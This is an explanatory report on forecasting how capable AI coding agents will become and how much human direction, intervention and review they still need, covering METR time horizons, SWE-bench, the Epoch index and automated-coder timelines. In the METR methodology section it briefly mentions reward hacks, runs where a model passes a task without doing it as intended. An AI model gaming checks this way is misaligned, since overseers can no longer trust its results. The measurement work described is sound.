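# Forecasting how capable AI coding assistants will become, and how much supervision they still need

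## What coding assistants do, and what a forecast about them must specify

AI coding assistants are programs that help people write, change or check software. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. The simplest assistants complete the line a programmer is typing. The most capable ones, called coding agents, take a written request, search a project's files, edit them, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Employers, universities and governments now plan around predictions of how capable these assistants will become and how much people will still need to direct and check them. Many of these predictions can't be scored because they don't specify which of several different things they refer to.

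### From finishing lines to finishing jobs

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of its assistant Copilot in June 2021. GitHub (2021) said Copilot drew on the surrounding code to suggest whole lines or entire functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). The programmer could accept the suggestion or keep typing. Chat assistants then let programmers ask in ordinary English for a wider range of help, such as a function, a batch of tests or an explanation. Programmers still fit the answer into the project by hand.

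*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) compares the stages. The unit of work grows from lines to functions and files, and then to whole features and tickets (a ticket is a written work item, such as a bug report). The risks also grow, from the minor distraction of a bad completion to a bad agent run that can alter a codebase, or the servers behind it, in ways nobody intended.

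Agents became widely known through Devin, which the startup Cognition demonstrated in March 2024, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Code followed in early 2025. OpenAI released its own agent, Codex, that May. The model behind the first Copilot was also called Codex.

### One job, from request to merge

Suppose a programmer at a small firm asks a coding assistant to find out why the monthly invoice export leaves out the last day of the month, and to fix it.

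A coding agent consists of a model and what *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) calls the harness, the ordinary software around the model that supplies it with tools. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, describes a harness that first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a note on which folders the agent may change. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as an instruction to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

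In the invoice case, the agent spends the early rounds searching for the export code and reading it. It may then write a plan, and some products can pause it until the user agrees. Next it edits the line where the date range stops a day early, adds a test for 31 January and runs the project's tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. One test fails because a different report relied on the old date range. The error text goes back into the prompt, the agent makes a second edit, and all the tests pass. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks a similar job into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

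The agent now opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that someone must accept before it becomes part of the product. A colleague reads it, asks why the other report also changed, and then merges the change or sends it back.

In Bolin's account of the loop, a turn ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. That message may announce success, ask a question, or be mistaken, so someone else still has to check whether the work is right. Li and colleagues collected 456,535 pull requests that agents had made by June 2025 and found that, in popular projects, people accepted agents' pull requests less often than those made by humans.

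### Why coding came early

Tests show the agent during a job whether its last edit worked. During training, they give the model's developer an automatic score for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike a legal brief, which takes a lawyer an hour to grade, a bug fix takes a computer a few seconds, so a lab can run the exercise millions of times. Automatic scoring makes it easy to compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers also had plenty of public code to train models on, and programmers were willing to try tools that other programmers had built for them.

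This advantage covers checkable tasks, the ones whose result a program can score quickly. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to running its agent for longer stretches, recommends stopping rules such as the number of tests passed, and notes that the more quantitative a check is, the more easily an agent can check its own work. Deciding whether the firm should offer an invoice export at all is a judgement task, one where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. A single job can include both kinds of task. The invoice bug reached customers because nobody had written a test for the last day of a month, so the broken code passed all its tests.

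### Capability, autonomy and usage

Talk of "progress in AI coding" slides between three quantities. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Autonomy is how long users let it run, and with how little checking. Usage is the share of code it writes. They often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse, but nothing forces them to. Here is an invented year at the invoice firm, which keeps fifty old tickets as a private test:

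| Month | What changed | Capability: test tickets solved | Autonomy: longest typical run without human input | Usage: agent's share of merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starting point | 40% | 5 minutes | 20% |
| April | A better model, under the same rules and on the same kinds of ticket | 60% | 5 minutes | 20% |
| July | The firm stops requiring approval of every command | 60% | 30 minutes | 20% |
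| October | The firm buys licences for the other half of its programmers | 60% | 30 minutes | 40% |

Someone who tracked only usage would report no progress until July and a sudden doubling in October, even though the model was no better in October than in April.

Usage data also suggest that how long an assistant works on its own depends only partly on the model's capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product also contributed. That explanation seems right but incomplete, since the mix of users was also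 changing quickly. The longest runs shortened somewhat after mid-January.

The same study compares its figures with one from METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The gap between five hours and the roughly 42 minutes of the extreme runs can't show that models have a large amount of unused ability, because METR's number is the time a human would need and the other is the time the model actually ran. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a job that takes a person five hours. Anthropic makes this point too, but still concludes that users give models less latitude than the models could handle.

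Autonomy can also jump because a company changes a default setting. When Anthropic gathered those data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. New users turned approvals off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. According to Anthropic's current documentation, ordinary interactive sessions now start in "auto" mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the user is asked about far fewer. That change alone could have immediately fulfilled a forecast that most sessions would soon run without manual approval.

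### The three parts of supervision

Supervision here means the human part of the work, which consists of direction (saying what to do), intervention (correcting course midway), and review (deciding whether to accept the result). In the invoice job, the typed request was direction, the colleague's reading of the pull request was review, and nobody intervened. If the fix is correct, the job was an unassisted success, meaning a task finished correctly with no human intervention between the request and the result.

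People keep the most control over direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to edit. A model's attributions from transcripts are imprecise, but the gap is wide enough that it would probably remain even with a fair amount of error.

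Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance than newcomers but interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had replaced one kind of supervision with another, so anyone who tracked only approvals would have concluded that supervision was disappearing.

Some users now supervise coding assistants almost entirely by reviewing the output. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes one who usually lets the agent run and checks the output at the end. In its survey, 40.2% of respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. How closely people watched depended on the task's risk and complexity, on trust and on time pressure.

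A coding agent that usually succeeds without help still needs review. If it gets nine jobs in ten right, but nobody can tell which one is wrong without reading all ten, review takes about as long as before. Reviewers save time only if they have a quick way to find the wrong one.

### Making a prediction that can fail

The claim "AI will write most code soon" was already true, close to true or far from true in 2026, depending on the denominator. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported. Particle News' *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* pointed out that Google had not said whether it was counting lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes. Across GitHub, agents started over 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17%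 in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at the code that other software depends on most, and found agents as co-authors of 10% of pull requests in May across a million critical open-source repositories.

A testable forecast needs a quantity, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. Here is one version, with an invented probability:

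*There is an 80% chance that agents will open more than half of all pull requests on GitHub in September 2027. GitHub's own annual report decides. If GitHub publishes no such figure by the end of 2027, the forecast is void.*

A forecast this specific can be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster above would get (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not, while someone who always answers 50% would get 0.25 every time. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, but over many forecasts, events given an 80% probability should happen about 80% of the time.

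The example is still fairly easy to get right, because a share that climbed from 17% to over 40% in six months may pass 50% well before the date. A more informative forecast would give a range, such as the shares that the forecaster thinks have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being exceeded.

The choice of data source needs as much care as the threshold. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a public tracker, put the agent-marked share of its sampled pull requests at 32.5% in late September, noticeably below GitHub's figure for the same month. Outside trackers depend on traces that agents leave, such as a line in the pull request naming Claude as co-author, and Claude Code lets users turn that line off. If enough users did, measured usage would fall while real usage stayed the same.

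The forecast also doesn't cover supervision, because agents could open every pull request on GitHub while people directed and reviewed each one. A claim about supervision needs its own measure, such as the share of agent-made pull requests that go live without a human reading them.

Two groups besides METR come up often in this kind of forecasting. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI models, computing power and benchmark results. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over AI research.

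Some forecasts concern product features, for example that agents will run unattended for days or that one person will manage dozens at once. Much of this already exists in some form. Claude Code has a command for setting a finishing condition, and a second model sends the agent back to work until the condition is met or a turn limit runs out. Other features start jobs on a schedule or launch hundreds of agents together. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the most autonomous setup as an orchestrator that works through a backlog by itself and involves people only when something fails. Forecasts about features are easy to resolve by checking the documentation, but a vendor can ship a three-day mode that rarely produces anything worth merging. It is better to forecast the feature and its results separately, for instance that a paying customer will be able to start a 72-hour run by a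 given date, and that at least half of such runs will end in a merged pull request.

Forecasts about coding products can be too vague to score. In 2025 Boris Cherny, lead engineer on Claude Code, said there was "a good chance" that people would have stopped using IDEs (integrated development environments, the editors in which programmers traditionally work) by the end of the year. Li and colleagues quote the remark, but elsewhere on the same page they drop the hedge and say that experts project "the death of the IDE" as early as the end of 2025. Scoring Cherny's forecast would require turning "a good chance" into a number, which readers might put anywhere from 55% to 90%, and specifying which people it covers. A usable version might give a 60% chance that fewer than half of professional developers, in a named survey in January 2026, would report having opened an IDE in the past week. This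 is still a weaker claim than the original, which taken literally means that nobody would be using an IDE.

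## How coding ability is measured and projected forward

Forecasting coding ability requires a measure that researchers can apply in the same way to this year's models and next year's. For about two years, they usually used scores on the SWE-bench benchmark. Much of the forecasting has since moved to METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit and can in principle keep rising as models improve, although in practice METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough.

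### SWE-bench, and why a percentage makes a poor trend line

In October 2023, a team led from Princeton University released SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the text of an issue, usually a bug report, and the project's code from before the maintainers fixed it. The model has to write its own fix. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some tests failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, and the rest check that nothing else broke. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the original study, solved about 2% of the tasks.

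Many of the tasks were vague or unfairly marked. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked, and AI companies began reporting scores on that version instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 33% of it at the time. The best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August, according to Aaron Staley's reply to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

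If a forecaster in April 2025 had drawn a straight line from 33% to 64%, it would have risen almost four points a month, reaching 100% in January 2026 and an impossible 120% by the summer. An S-shaped curve avoids impossible scores, but the forecaster has to guess where it levels off, which depends on how many of the tasks are broken. Even a correct guess would only give the date on which the test stops being useful. The percentage doesn't show whether going from 90% to 95% takes a slightly better model or a far better one.

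OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and judged that about 59% of them had faulty tests or descriptions, so a correct fix could be marked wrong. They also found that leading models could reproduce details of some original fixes, presumably because the projects are public and were in the training data. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

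Two months later, Anthropic reported a score of about 94% on Verified for its model Claude Mythos Preview. If OpenAI's audit was right, roughly 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, so a model that failed only about 30 tasks must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones, either by guessing unstated requirements or by reproducing memorized fixes. When scores are this high, a gap of a few points between two models is very weak evidence about which is better at programming.

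### How METR turns test results into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no upper limit, so it can compare models that would score zero and near-perfect on most single benchmarks. The horizon is two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

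The original suite had 170 tasks, all scored by a program. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

To get those times, METR paid skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.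 METR estimated the times for 21 tasks because it had no usable human times for them.

The people METR timed were new to the code. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

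Next, the model attempts each task in six independent runs, according to METR's public dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 2025 study used about eight. Staff then look for reward hacks, which are runs that passed without the model doing the task as intended, and rescore them. METR counts every run as a success or a failure, and if a task has a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

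The last step fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of t lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from four to eight. A computer searches for the h and b that best match the model's record of passes and failures.

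### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo posted in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%. These two numbers fix b. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25), with times in minutes, must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The difference between the logarithms is 2.45, which makes b about 0.56. For an eight-hour task, log₂ 137 − log₂ 480 is −1.81, so

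p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.56 × 1.81)) ≈ 0.27

GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours, should therefore finish about 66% of the jobs in this suite that take a person one hour and about 27% of those that take an eight-hour working day. The success rate falls slowly as jobs get longer, since each doubling in length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

These are averages over very uneven tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on a task it has just failed will often be a waste of time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of sets of repeated runs, the model either passed every time or failed every time, compared with the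 roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of what makes a task hard for a model evidently has little to do with how long it takes a person.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, about 28 seconds for GPT-5, but this figure is too unreliable to use. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, listed its limits on METR's website in January 2026. He estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa was also cautious about the 80% horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters and a model that improves on long tasks can therefore appear to get worse at short ones.

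In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original task suite with a larger one and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. With the same b, its predicted success rate on an eight-hour task rises from 27% to about 34%, although the model itself had not changed.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to doubling at regular intervals. In the 2025 study, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

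Kwa and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from SWE-bench's time labels, which estimate how long someone familiar with the project would need and may understate how long an outsider takes on the easier tasks. That explanation is plausible, but the difference also shows that using other tasks and labels can halve the estimated doubling time.

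By August 2025 the trend seemed to have sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year's models, 185 for 2024's and 210 over the longer run. He called the 2025 pace somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

Time Horizon 1.1 made the recent trend look faster again. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the later models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper.

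| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | about 135 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025, using old estimates for the oldest models | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (165 with the old tasks) |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (109 with the old tasks) |
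| METR, November 2026 | recent models, with new and harder tasks | about 3.6 months, or 110 days |

The table fits a single speed-up around 2024 at least as well as one that continued through 2026. METR's January doubling time for models since 2024 was already 89 days, which is shorter than the 3.6 months in the last row. People often quote the first and last rows together, as a fall from seven months to 3.6, which makes it look as if progress kept speeding up through 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January release, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

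The post attributed the faster progress to a rapid increase in the computing power AI companies used for reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of the total computing power used. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three measures, and noted that all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. The faster doubling time is therefore evidence about checkable tasks, and may not apply to the rest of a programmer's job.

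### Running out of long tasks

Strong models were hard to measure precisely with the suite almost as soon as METR enlarged it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. That left so few unsolved tasks that the data could set a lower bound on the model's time horizon but barely constrain the upper bound.

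On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the dashboard, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had come out more than three months before the warning, so some earlier estimates, including the upper part of the range for Opus 4.6, had circulated without it.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. METR had mostly avoided this expense by estimating how long tasks would take people. It had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

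METR published results on a harder set of tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much more open-ended, and models did worse on those that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

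The 27-hour estimate isn't directly comparable with the older series because it comes from new tasks. In the January suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which implies a doubling every three to four months. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November implies a doubling only every eight months or so. This apparent slowdown more likely means that the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, or that the 12-hour estimate was too high, since its interval reached down to 5.3 hours. METR's own trend estimate is safer than a line drawn between two headline figures.

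### Projecting a year ahead

If H is the current horizon and D is the doubling time in months, the horizon after m months is H × 2^(m/D). Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 27 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 270 hours, by November 2027. The older doubling time of seven months gives about 89 hours. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours to a month, so the first forecast is for jobs of more than a month and a half and the second is for jobs of about two weeks.

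After two years, the same two assumptions give horizons of about 2,700 and 290 hours. Errors in the doubling time compound, unlike errors in the starting point. If the true horizon today were half of 27 hours, every date in the forecast would be later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months on the fast trend and seven on the slow one. For forecasts of more than a year or so, it is usually better to spend effort on estimating the doubling time than on the latest model's exact score.

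A projected horizon of 270 hours also means only a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length. If the 80% horizon stayed four to six times shorter, it would be between 45 and 68 hours. It is uncertain whether that ratio still holds for the newest models, and a firm that wanted 95% reliability would have no measured horizon to project from.

Very long horizons are hard to interpret even if the arithmetic is right. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. For a long task, it wants each step to depend on earlier ones, as when debugging a system where every fix exposes another fault. Cotra points out that such tasks are rarer at longer lengths. One person has to do most of a one-hour debugging job, but a team can split a month-long project into tickets, and almost has to split a year-long one.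 If agents could do the splitting well, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a project is itself a long and difficult task.

METR's original tasks are all self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person, while most human projects that last months involve collaboration. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none, but he could not answer this from METR's results. The answer would be the most useful thing to know for a forecast about supervision.

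### Is the exponential trend an artefact?

Some critics argue that METR's method more or less guarantees the trend it finds. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to fall on the trend line. METR also tends to test models that it expects to advance the state of the art, and AI companies are trying to improve on this kind of task.

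The argument about the curve is weak because METR fits each model's curve without using its release date, so the fit can't by itself make horizons grow at a steady rate over time. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* also pointed out that many other curves lead to the same exponential trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) partially checked this on different tasks, mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. It compared METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as the time people need increases. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking of models, and their horizons were of the same order of magnitude.

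The point about what companies train on is much stronger, and Kwa more or less concedes it. To build a scored task that doesn't overstate the models' ability, METR would have to make it more realistic than the tasks AI companies build for training, and those companies have far more money to spend on building tasks.

A different worry is that task length and difficulty may not rise together. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept the logistic form but replaced log₂ t with a spline, a flexible curve that was shared by all the models and fitted to the results. Their only constraint on its shape was that longer tasks could never count as easier. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three minutes.

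Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they fitted both curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others, theirs scored better than the simpler curve on all twelve of their measures.

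They also found an odd result, which I think supports using the chart as a record of progress but not taking its hours literally.

Their statistical model gives each AI model an ability score that has no unit. When these scores were rescaled and plotted in place of the hours, they matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on software tasks better than it tracks the length of job a model can do. The tasks in their data end at 30 hours, and nothing guarantees that difficulty keeps rising steadily with length beyond that. If difficulty leveled off again, say between 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement in models could move the horizon through that range in a few months. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could barely increase even as models kept improving.

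### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats each task's human time as exact, though it may rest on two or three attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November with that uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
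|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer | Horizons 28–47% higher |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times higher or lower |

The slope is largely unchanged because most of these errors affect all models alike. If three successive models have measured horizons of one, two and four hours, and every human time is too low by a factor of 2.3, the true horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double from one model to the next. On the fast trend, an error of that size moves a forecast date by a little over four months.

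An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and neither ErnestScribbler nor METR can rule one out. Suppose METR's times are correct for one-hour tasks but double the true time for tasks it lists as eight hours. A model family that seems to go from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months, would really have gone from one hour to four, doubling every six months. ErnestScribbler suggests that an error could grow with task length because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

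Kwa had reported a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa thinks the long-run trend would hold, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000 and a moderate error at one end would barely change the slope. This argument is convincing for the seven-month figure, but less so for a trend fitted only to the last two years, which covers a much narrower range and depends on the tasks with the worst time estimates.

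Some of those estimates appear to be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that its author wrote in an easy and a hard version for HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

Kwa also notes that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise human times by about 25%, while using faster programmers, such as those at leading AI companies, would lower them. The error bars on horizon estimates had usually been about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5 was first estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one. The horizon also depends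 heavily on the kind of work. For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

### How little the past settles about the curve

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would still have to choose which curve to extend. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and without such a sign, estimating where the curve flattens is almost pure guesswork.

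Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, repeated the exercise on the Time Horizon 1.1 data and was less reassured. He fitted four reasonable growth models. They fit the past data about equally well, with nearly identical Brier scores, but their predictions differed widely. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since a system that could do any task would have an infinite time horizon. He says there is little data on how quickly that would happen.

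The projections of 89 and 270 hours both assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, and they differ only in that rate. The plausible range is therefore wider, and a careful forecaster would put some probability below 89 hours, in case progress slows, and some above 270.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, doesn't use human completion times. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, using the same family of statistical methods as Nguyen and Fithian. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen so that the gap between them predicts the results as well as possible. Suppose models A and B both score near 100% on an old benchmark, but A gets 20% on a newer one and B gets 60%. The old benchmark can no longer separate them, but the new one places B higher on the same scale. Having results from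 the same models on both benchmarks lets Epoch extend the index as models approach top scores on older benchmarks, without paying people to do 32-hour tasks.

The index is a useful check on METR because it doesn't depend on a single test suite or on estimates of how long tasks take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the index also began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, so METR's choice of tasks is less likely to have caused the acceleration METR measured. The check is only partly independent because companies train for many of the same benchmarks. Some critics also deny that any single scale of capability is meaningful.

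The index has two drawbacks for forecasting coding ability. It mixes programming with other subjects, and its points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. Epoch had earlier put the trend at about 14 points a year, which would bring the record to around 188 in November 2027. Nobody can tell from that score whether such a model could fix the invoice export unaided, or how long a job its user could safely hand over.

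## The case that coding will soon be automated

The case for early automation starts with the trend in time horizons, which has held since 2019 and steepened around 2024. Proponents add that coding agents now help build better coding agents, so future progress may be even faster than the recent pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if this feedback compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, within a year.

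The speed-up in AI progress doesn't prove that AI is accelerating its own development. Epoch AI found that two straight lines best described the speed-up on three of its four measures. One line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the other was for all other models. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. That could happen without AI doing any research, so the claim that progress will keep getting faster needs separate evidence.

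### What "automated coder" means

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed case, which centers on a milestone it calls the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A company could meet this definition while its engineers were still very useful, because the definition only compares losing the engineers with losing the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers produce 100 units of software a month without AI, the AI produces 110 without engineers, and together they produce 200. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but without them it would still lose nearly half its output. Supervision could therefore still be worth paying for after the forecast date for the automated coder.

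### How the model arrives at a date

The project's AI Futures Model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the software uses it. In the original version, a forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need, the current doubling time, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. The model uses these to calculate how much effective compute the milestone requires, then simulates how quickly a leading company gets there. As AI takes over more of the coding, researchers can run their experiments sooner and find efficiency gains faster. Effective compute then grows faster, which automates more coding.

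In the Q1 2026 update, two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their inputs:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time | 5.5 months, cut to 4 | 5.5 months, cut to 4.5 |
| Median date for the automated coder | late 2029, moved to mid-2028 | early 2032, moved to mid-2030 |

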